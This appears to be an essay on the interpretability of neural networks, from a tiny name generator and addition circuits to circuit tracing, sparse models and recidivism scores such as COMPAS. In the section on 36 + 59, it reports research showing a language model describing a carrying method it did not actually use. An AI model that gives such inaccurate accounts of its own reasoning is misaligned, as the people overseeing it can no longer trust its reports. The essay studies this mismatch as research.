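One of the twenty names Karpathy lists is "karia", which took six runs of the network. The program fed in the marker and drew k, fed in k and drew a, and continued through r, i and a until it drew the marker again, which ends a name.

The fourth run chose the i. The program looked up the 16 numbers for r and the 16 for the fourth position, and added them. The attention heads compared r with the opening marker, k, a and r itself. The remaining stages produced 27 scores, which the program divided by a "temperature" of 0.5. This doubles the scores, so a symbol that would have been twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. The program then drew one symbol at random according to the resulting probabilities.

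An engineer can make the program print all of this. The run contains 3,504 multiplications by a learned weight, one for each parameter outside the two embedding tables, and a few hundred others. With invented values, one line of the printout might be:

```
layer0.mlp_fc1, row 23, column 4:  0.113 × −0.842 = −0.095
```

A person with a calculator could check the whole run within a few days. The weight in this line is the 2,500th parameter in the order the file stores them. The lender's engineers could not say what their 20,317th parameter was for, and no one can say what this one is for either, although the code is short enough that anyone can find where it belongs. It connects the fourth number entering the feed-forward layer to the 23rd of the layer's 64 units. The code doesn't show what the 23rd unit contributes to a name. The unit's position is also arbitrary, because if an engineer swapped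 two units, along with all the weights into and out of them, 64 numbers would change places and every output would stay the same, apart from rounding.

The labels in the code don't explain what the numbers mean either. The attention stage computes lists of numbers called queries, keys and values, but the code specifies only how a query enters the calculation. Karpathy suggests that at the second m of "emma" the model might learn a query that looks for recent vowels. Someone would have to study the trained model to find out whether any of its four heads does this.

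Someone who asks why "i" followed "kar" probably expects an answer such as "many names on the list continue that way". The printout contains no names or counts of names. It shows that 16 products added up to the score for "i", and that each product came from earlier sums. Chance also played a part. If "i" had a probability of 30 per cent and "e" had 15, the draw could have produced "kare" instead. The file fixes the starting point of its random numbers, so repeating the run under the same conditions gives the same letter, but this doesn't explain why that letter was chosen.

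A simpler model's choices can be explained in the expected way. Karpathy advises readers to build up the program through six versions, and the first has no network, only a table of how often one symbol follows another. With 27 symbols, the table has 729 entries, each with a plain meaning. If this model puts i after r, a reader can look up how often i followed r in the names. But the table uses only the previous character, so it treats the r in "kar" like the r in "pr". The second version replaces the counts with a small network and sets its numbers by gradient descent. From that version on, the numbers no longer have individual meanings, even though the second version has neither attention nor Adam.

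### What the code fixes and what the data fix

Because the code fixes the form of the calculation, a reader can establish some facts about every possible output without running anything. A generated name has at most 16 characters, all of which occur somewhere in the data, and each character depends only on the ones before it and the random draw. But the reader cannot learn from the code that u usually follows q, or that names often begin with a consonant. Karpathy mentions both as regularities that the parameters pick up from the list.

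microgpt downloads the names only if it finds no file called input.txt, so anyone can train a different model by putting other text in that file, without changing the code. Karpathy suggests city names, Pokémon names, English words or short poems. Kartones trained the reorganised copy on five-letter words from the novel *Dune*, and four of its twenty outputs were real words that were not in the training list. In the comments under Karpathy's file, other programmers describe adapted versions that produce emoji stories and melodies.

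Even the number of parameters depends partly on the data. Each distinct character adds 32 parameters, 16 in the token embeddings and 16 in the output layer. If the list also used all the capital letters, the same 200 lines would produce a model with 53 symbols and 5,024 parameters.

Omissions from the data also affect the model. If someone deleted every name beginning with k before training, the new model would rarely start a name with k, and "karia" would become very unlikely. An auditor who compared the learning programs behind the two models would find them identical.

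### What large models add

Karpathy goes through the same parts again to explain what changes between microgpt and a system such as ChatGPT. The main differences are these:

| | microgpt | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 32,033 names | Trillions of tokens of filtered text |
| Symbols | 27 characters | About 100,000 pieces of text |
| Layers | 1 | Often more than 100 |
| Parameters | 4,192 | Hundreds of billions or more |
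| One training step | One name | Millions of tokens |
| Further training | None | Curated conversations, then scored responses |

The upper end of the parameter range has since risen. Kimi K3, a 2026 model whose weights are public, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models. That is nearly 670 million times as many as microgpt has. Large models also run on specialised processors that handle many numbers at once, and they use several variations on the attention and feed-forward stages.

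Karpathy says none of this alters the core algorithm, and he is right about the basic loop. Large models still turn text into tokens, compute probabilities for the next token, follow slopes to adjust the parameters, and generate text by drawing a token and feeding it back. His claim needs more caution for the last row of the table. Training on curated conversations changes only the data, but in the next stage the model produces responses, and people, another program or a second learned model score them. The loss formula above doesn't fully describe this stage, because the scores now determine which responses become more likely. When the scorer is a learned model, its own unexplained parameters help determine those of the model being trained.

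### "It is only simple code"

Karpathy writes that no magic is happening and that "the mechanism is fully contained in the 200 lines". This accurately describes the learning program and the form of the calculation. The file, the list of names and the starting point for the random numbers are also enough to reproduce the trained model. People sometimes dismiss the opacity of language models by pointing out how little code they need.

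The claim fails if it means that anyone who understands the code understands the model. Suppose a reader changes the number of training steps from 1,000 to 0. The code is just as readable and the network has the same form, but the output is a jumble of letters. The difference between the jumble and "karia" comes entirely from the parameters. The learned model also doesn't depend on this particular code. Kartones added a mode that saves the parameters and later generates names from them without training. An engineer could load the same numbers into a program in another language and get the same probabilities.

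The program's length also doesn't indicate how large or complex its model is. Kartones doubled the number of layers and the width of the network and got 26,816 parameters. (This version, which also had more heads and ran for 3,000 training steps, ended with a printed loss of 2.1404.) Setting the width to 1,600 and the number of layers to 48 would produce about 1.5 billion parameters without adding a line, though the program would be far too slow to train them.

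### "Then nobody can know how it works"

Anyone can measure microgpt's behaviour directly, so it goes too far to call the model unknowable because its numbers are unexplained. An engineer can feed in q and read off the exact probability that u comes next. Running the network 703 times gives the probabilities after the opening marker, after every single letter and after every pair of letters. These probabilities fully describe how the model begins its names, but they don't explain how the parameters produce them.

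Some questions about individual outputs are also easy to answer. The program labels its twenty names as new, but the code never compares them with the list, and two of them are "anna" and "lara". Kartones added a check that colours each output according to whether it is on the list and whether the model trained on it. Duede and Davey similarly argue that if an opaque network produces a mathematical proof and a transparent proof-checker verifies it, mathematicians can know that the theorem is true without knowing how the network found the proof. This works only where there is a test for a correct answer, and there is no such test for whether "i" was the right letter after "kar".

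The parameters can be studied, and researchers have already worked out some small networks. Recent experiments suggest that other language models can do part of this work. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked what they did, repeating a study by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. It also named three of four Atari games from the weights of networks trained to play them, each network about three times the size of microgpt. Kundu notes, however, that published lists of what the console's memory holds mattered to this result.

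Kundu tested Claude on language models closer to microgpt. They also work one character at a time, but have about 1,700 times as many parameters. Claude saw only their middle layers and could use Python to analyse them. In all 15 attempts, it correctly identified an attention head that copies earlier text. But when asked about the training language, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one model had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. In the original study, GPT-6 Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts, on different networks. Kundu concludes that Claude could read structures it recognised in the weights but guessed what was likely about the training data. Such answers need independent checking, because they come from a model with far more unexplained parameters than the one under study. Kundu could confirm Claude's answers about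 the copying heads only by comparing them with separate measurements.

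## Two networks that add, and how their methods were found

No one has worked out what any single parameter in microgpt is for, but researchers have reconstructed how some other trained networks reach their answers. In this work, called reverse engineering or mechanistic interpretability, they try to recover a network's algorithm from its trained weights. Addition is a convenient subject because the right answers are already known, and the only open question is how the network gets them.

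### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

On an ordinary clock, three hours after ten is one. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112. A sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 50 + 80 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network is the same general type as microgpt but has about 226,000 weights. It takes two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers. As in microgpt, the numbers are only labels, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 is next to 50.

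There are 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and kept the rest for testing. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the others, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the unseen ones climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of late, sudden improvement in 2022, and researchers call it grokking.

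### Numbers as angles

Nanda examined the weights and found that the network places each number on a circle. It uses five circles, each with its own frequency k, and the number n sits k × n/113 of a turn around the circle. The network then favours the answer c with the highest total:

```
score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)   for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52
```

On the circle with frequency 14, leaving out whole turns, 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° past a full turn. The number 17 also sits at 38.2°, because 50 + 80 is 130, which is 113 steps past 17, and 113 steps always make a whole number of turns.

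The network stores the cosines and sines of the angles and combines them using the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. In this example, 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) is 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. The attention and feed-forward stages approximate these multiplications, and the output layer compares the result with the angle of every possible c.

The table scores four candidate answers to 50 + 80, with totals calculated before rounding:

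| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

A single circle can't reliably separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. On the circle with frequency 14, the answer 25 scores 0.998, almost the same as 17, because the eight steps between them come to just under a full turn. The other circles separate the two. Over all five circles, 33 and 1 tie for the highest score among the wrong answers, and the correct answer scores well above both. The table counts the circles equally, whereas the trained network gives some more weight than others.

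### How the researchers tested the account

A formula can match a network's answers without describing how the network gets them, because any correct method of addition produces 17 here. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for traces of the formula inside the network, then altered the network to see what happened.

The embeddings contain only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any real extent, and the later stages use five of those. The formula, with a fitted strength for each frequency, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen questions fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. The part of the scores that the formula leaves out therefore seems to be mostly noise.

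Of the 512 units in the feed-forward layer, 433 closely follow a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their expressions raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed performance, but removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. When the researchers deleted the parts of the feed-forward layer's output that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports a successful replication for addition modulo 113.

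Knowing the method also let the researchers follow its growth during training. At each stage they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the angle method developed in the weights, although accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, while the network was losing its memorised answers. The researchers attribute the loss to weight decay, a part of the learning program that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so penalises solutions that need large weights. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never showed the jump in accuracy.

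*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking as a competition between two families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. (A circuit is the part of a network that does a particular job.) This account partly answers the critics of Duede and Davey, who want to know why training arrives at the weights it does. It explains why training replaced one kind of solution with another, but not why it produced the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 rather than five others.

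Duede and Davey's imagined mathematician could not say what algorithm her trained network was carrying out. For this network, someone can.

### Clock and pizza

The explanation may not hold for another network trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the angle method, which they call the Clock. A version whose attention stage was the same for every input also put the numbers on circles, but it used the circles differently.

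We can illustrate the second method, the Pizza, with an ordinary clock face. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, 10 and 6, and 9 and 7 all add up to 4 on a clock, and the midpoints between the hours in each pair all lie on the straight line from 2 to 8. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line through the centre. The network can therefore average the positions of its two inputs and find the sum from the slice of the pizza that contains the midpoint. This fails when the two hours are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but the midpoint of both pairs is the centre of the face.

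On a single circle, the two methods give these scores:

```
Clock:  cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)
Pizza:  |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)
```

The additional factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On the twelve-hour face, the factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3 and zero for 1 and 7. The Clock method has to multiply its inputs together, which a working attention stage can do. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from units that set negative numbers to zero.

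Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart because the formulas predict different behaviour. In the network with constant attention, but not in the standard one, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b, as the Pizza formula requires. When the researchers isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. With only one circle, this network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely at certain distances between the inputs. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, because each circle works at some of the distances where the others fail. The standard network, also limited to three circles, got every sum right.

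As the researchers gradually changed the strength of the attention stage and the width of the network, the method that the trained networks used changed abruptly. Many networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel. Others used neither method and arranged the numbers along a line or a more tangled curve.

The two learning programs differed only in small settings, and both networks learned to add, but an accurate account of one network would have been false of the other. An explanation of a model may therefore stop being accurate once the model is retrained. If the lender in the loan example had paid for a full analysis of its network last year, its engineers could not assume that the analysis applied to this year's network.

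*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tries to describe both methods as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The paper re-examines the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues trained. One group of its units has a frequency of 15, so each unit in the group peaks about every 59/15, or 3.93, numbers. If such a unit responds strongly to 20, it also responds strongly to 16 and 24. This narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number, and groups with other spacings narrow it further until one candidate stands out. The paper finds the same pattern in a Clock network.

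The common description is compatible with the other two. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* notes that many different circuits can implement one algorithm, and the Clock and the Pizza can both be ways of combining approximate remainders. But the common description is coarser and leaves out opposite pairs, which someone would need to know about to predict where a Pizza network will make mistakes.

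### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can also add, although it learned mainly from text and nobody trained it solely to add. Its individual units are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. The largest version has 30 million components, called features, of which only about 235 are active on an average token. These features are parts of a calculation, unlike the features scored in feature attribution, which are input facts. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

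For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features raise or lower one another and finally the output. They prune the graph and group similar features by hand. For 36 + 59, the graph has these paths:

- A last-digit path starts from features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9. They activate a feature for that combination, which acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and favours sums ending in 5.
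- A rough path combines "near 36" with "near 60" and favours sums near 92.
- A third path, of medium precision, also contributes to the size of the sum.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither the rough path nor the last-digit path could have produced it alone.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by changing the activity of features inside the original model. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which was about the right size but had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91 instead, and the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the rough path but did not affect the last-digit path.

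The model also uses the 6-and-9 feature outside arithmetic exercises. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which the model predicted. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that handles 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

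The last-digit path does arithmetic modulo 10, which resembles the smaller network's task. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly by size and partly by their remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100, which is consistent with the Clock method. But some important features in Haiku, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit a description based on circles.

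### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to describe briefly how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it correctly gives 95. But when the researchers traced the output 95 in this longer exchange, they found the same features as before, with separate paths for size and last digit.

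Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of producing sums. Training doesn't necessarily make the explanation match the method. Lipton's warning that an explanation can be plausible but misleading applies here, since a reader who checked the model's explanation against the arithmetic would find no error.

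The evidence against the reply is strong but indirect. The graph describes a substitute that reproduces the model imperfectly, so it could in principle omit a carrying step that the model uses. But the researchers changed the last digit of the answer without changing its approximate size, as expected if separate paths produce the two. A single sum can't show how often models' stated reasons are wrong, but other researchers have measured this directly.

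### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each grid and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit connects to just a few others.

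The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

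Gao and colleagues froze every node outside a circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they disabled only the circuit, performance collapsed. Across the tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One of the circuits also helped researchers discover an error. Python programmers can put lists inside lists, so the model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two. Its circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model underestimate the depth of nesting. They tested the complete model on long lists, and it failed as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Predicting a mistake that nobody had been looking for is a harder test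 of an explanation than fitting known results.

For a model of a given size, more zero weights make the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but the team has not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. (Kimi K3 is on the order of 100,000 times larger.) Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think the models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also report preliminary results from training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two, in the hope of explaining the ordinary model through the sparse one.

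*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines what individual weights are for in sparse models, a question no one can answer for microgpt. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, and weights of zero need no explanation. In ordinary networks, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. How opaque individual parameters are therefore depends partly on how people train the model.

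### What the explanations cost and how much they cover

The three projects required different amounts of work and explained different things:

| Explanation | Human effort | Behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | Considerable manual work, by the team's own account | All 12,769 possible questions |
| 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | A few hours for a prompt of some tens of words, once the substitute exists | One prompt at a time |
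| Sparse models (Gao and colleagues) | About one researcher-day per circuit | Three tasks worked out by hand, chosen because they looked simple |

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the proportion is hard to quantify. The team chose the prompts, so the figure isn't a success rate for ordinary use. The cases they published come from the successful quarter, and even in those, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

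Researchers can measure some of what is missing. In a smaller test model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's half of the time, excluding tokens that were too easy to predict. In Haiku, the largest substitute's reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. To make a graph match the model exactly on one prompt, researchers add "error nodes", which make up the difference but have no interpretation. The graphs also take the attention stage as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but the graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

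Some of this work is becoming easier. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public weights, and a website for exploring them. Somebody still has to interpret the graphs. Anthropic suggests that AI systems might help, though people would have to check the systems' answers, as Kundu did.

### Whom such an account would serve

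Anyone can check 36 + 59 = 95 by hand, so a trace would matter more for answers that can't be checked so easily. Lindsey and colleagues tried a medical example in which a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure. The model was asked which other symptom to check for, and it suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the features for pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to a group of features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not mentioned in the prompt. The preeclampsia features in turn favoured visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about reduced appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

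A doctor could compare this route with her own reasoning. The patient could do little with the graph, so she would need a doctor who understood it to explain that the system had produced preeclampsia as a likely diagnosis, mainly because she was pregnant and had high blood pressure. In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and gave a tidy written rationale, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it was actually comparing one heart condition with another. The team warns that its medical example does not justify relying on such answers without a human expert.

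Interpretability researchers design their tools for other specialists. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use without an interactive viewer, which takes time to learn. They expect the methods to be useful to the extent that people who research and use AI can understand and trust them, but the people affected by AI often neither research nor use it.

Even if engineers traced the loan applicant's refusal completely, she would learn how the network reached its decision but not whether the decision was justified. They might find that the network combined self-employment with the lack of a guarantor into an internal signal for high risk. A regulator could act on that finding, especially if the same signal appeared in thousands of other cases. But the signal might only reflect whom past staff chose to lend to, and the network's circuits would not show that.

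The time required would also limit who gets an explanation. If tracing a loan decision took three hours, a lender that refused 10,000 people a month would need nearly 190 full-time analysts. At the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues estimate for their own prompts, about 7,500 of those applicants would still not get a satisfying explanation.

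## Recidivism scores and the limits of short rules

OpenAI's sparse models were easier to read than ordinary ones but less capable for their size. Some researchers think this tradeoff is unnecessary for many decisions about people, because a few readable rules predict as well as any other method. Their best-known example is predicting recidivism, which in this field usually means a new arrest within two or three years.

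Many US courts use a commercial product called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate this risk. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its core version uses the answers to 137 questions that officials ask defendants after arrest, such as whether their parents were ever in jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10 for general recidivism and another for violent recidivism. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are deciles, so a 10 puts a defendant in the riskiest tenth of a comparison group and does not mean that he is certain to reoffend.

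Equivant, which owns COMPAS, does not disclose how it calculates the score from the answers. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the method is probably not complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, without a standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the method if Equivant published it. In Burrell's terms, COMPAS is opaque mainly because of secrecy.

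Rudin also describes practical problems that secrecy makes worse. If staff enter 1 per cent of the answers wrongly, about three-quarters of all questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. The score also doesn't account for how serious the current offence is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

### State v. Loomis

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge referred to the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

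Loomis appealed. He argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a secret calculation, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It noted that he had seen his scores and could check the answers used to calculate them, and that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

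The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any sentencing report that includes the scores to warn that the company keeps the calculation secret, that the scores rely on group data, that studies have raised questions about how COMPAS classifies minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS for Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

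By checking the answers, Loomis could have found a typing mistake, like the monthly income entered in the yearly box in the loan example, but he could not have learned whether COMPAS gave too much weight to a correct answer.

Outsiders can measure a score's mistakes without seeing how it is calculated. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* reports that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been misclassified as higher risk. Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated white defendants as low risk almost twice as often as Black ones.

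ProPublica also fitted its own formula to the scores and found that race helped to predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that this doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so if COMPAS combines those two in a nonlinear way, race might improve a simpler formula's predictions even if COMPAS doesn't use it. The objection doesn't affect the error rates, which ProPublica got by comparing scores with later events.

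### Two facts, three rules

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted better than people with no training. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), they recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS 65 per cent.

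Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression using only two facts, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS with its 137 questions. All these figures are modest, given that about 45 per cent of the defendants in the Broward records reoffended within two years. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55 per cent of the time.

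*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment with untrained people and got nearly identical results, but statistical models beat people on three other sets of records. The models' lead was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such immediate feedback either. This is evidence for using a statistical model, but it doesn't show that the model has to be complicated or secret.

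Rudin's main exhibit is even simpler than the two-fact regression, because using it requires no arithmetic. A learning program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced it from the Broward data:

```
if      age is 18–20 and sex is male            → predict arrest
else if age is 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences     → predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences              → predict arrest
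else                                            → predict no arrest
```

This is the whole learned model, and it predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. Rudin reports that its false positive and false negative rates on the Broward data are similar to those of COMPAS.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of:

```
share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules
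```

The person running the program chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the share of mistakes by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute.

Anyone can apply the list and see its oddities. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a woman of the same age and record. It predicts arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offences until the day he turns 24. If COMPAS contains similar jumps, defendants cannot find them.

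A second program, RiskSLIM, produces points tables. Rudin gives one that predicts arrest within three years of release:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| Any prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total determines the estimated risk, which is 1/(1 + e^(1 − total)). A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1 per cent. With one point fewer, his risk would be exactly 50 per cent.

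### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin disputes the common belief that accuracy requires complexity. She writes that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more from being able to interpret the results, which let them find errors in the data and false assumptions about the data. FICO asked entrants in its 2018 credit risk competition to build a black box and then explain it, but one team submitted an interpretable model that performed just as well.

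Rudin thinks this happens because data are limited and allow many models to fit about equally well. She calls this set of models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis, and this last step is the weakest part of the argument, because a large set of good models could in principle contain only complicated ones.

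Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals. The rule list predicts no arrest for a 24-year-old with three prior offences. If those offences led to three prior arrests, the points table gives him a risk of 73.1 per cent. These two models cover different periods, but models for the same period can conflict in the same way. A complete explanation of his result would therefore include somebody's choice of one good model over another. Rudin sees this freedom as an advantage because experts can pick the version that makes most sense to them, but their choice can change the prediction for the 24-year-old.

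Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations are a poor substitute for readable models. If a simple approximation agrees with a black box 90 per cent of the time, it gets the black box's output wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. If it agreed every time, it could replace the black box. She suggests that governments forbid black boxes in high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would make companies report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She sees the market as an obstacle, because a company can charge for COMPAS but would struggle to sell three short rules.

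Later evidence on recidivism mostly supports her. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review, found that logistic regression performed about as well as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. But the studies it covers used different records and measured different offences, so the review is weaker evidence than a direct comparison on one dataset.

### Images and text

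These results may not carry over to other kinds of data. The methods may perform alike on recidivism because age and criminal record contain most of the data's information about future arrests, leaving little for a complex model to add. Photographs, recordings and text contain far more structure, and a single pixel or letter means little on its own. Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech.

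Rudin offers a partial solution for images. Her colleagues built a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. The similarity scores determine the answer, so the explanation describes a real part of the calculation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But the network also learned how to measure similarity, so a viewer can see which throats it compared but not how it calculated their similarity.

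Nobody has written a short rule list that can hold a conversation as a general-purpose language model can. Rudin's argument is strongest for data kept in tables, such as the records of courts, lenders and benefit offices.

### Facts on the path that did not matter

Even a very short model can give a misleading reason. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with high debt, and also anyone who has both a low income and a record of late payments. It writes this policy as a decision tree that tests income first:

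```
if income is low:
    if debt is high:              refuse
    else if payments were late:   refuse
    else:                         approve
else:
    if debt is high:              refuse
    else:                         approve
```

An applicant with a low income and high debt follows the first branch to a refusal. If the lender reads out her path, it will tell her "your income is low and your debt is high". She may reasonably conclude that a better-paid job would help, but it would not, because the other branch also refuses everyone with high debt.

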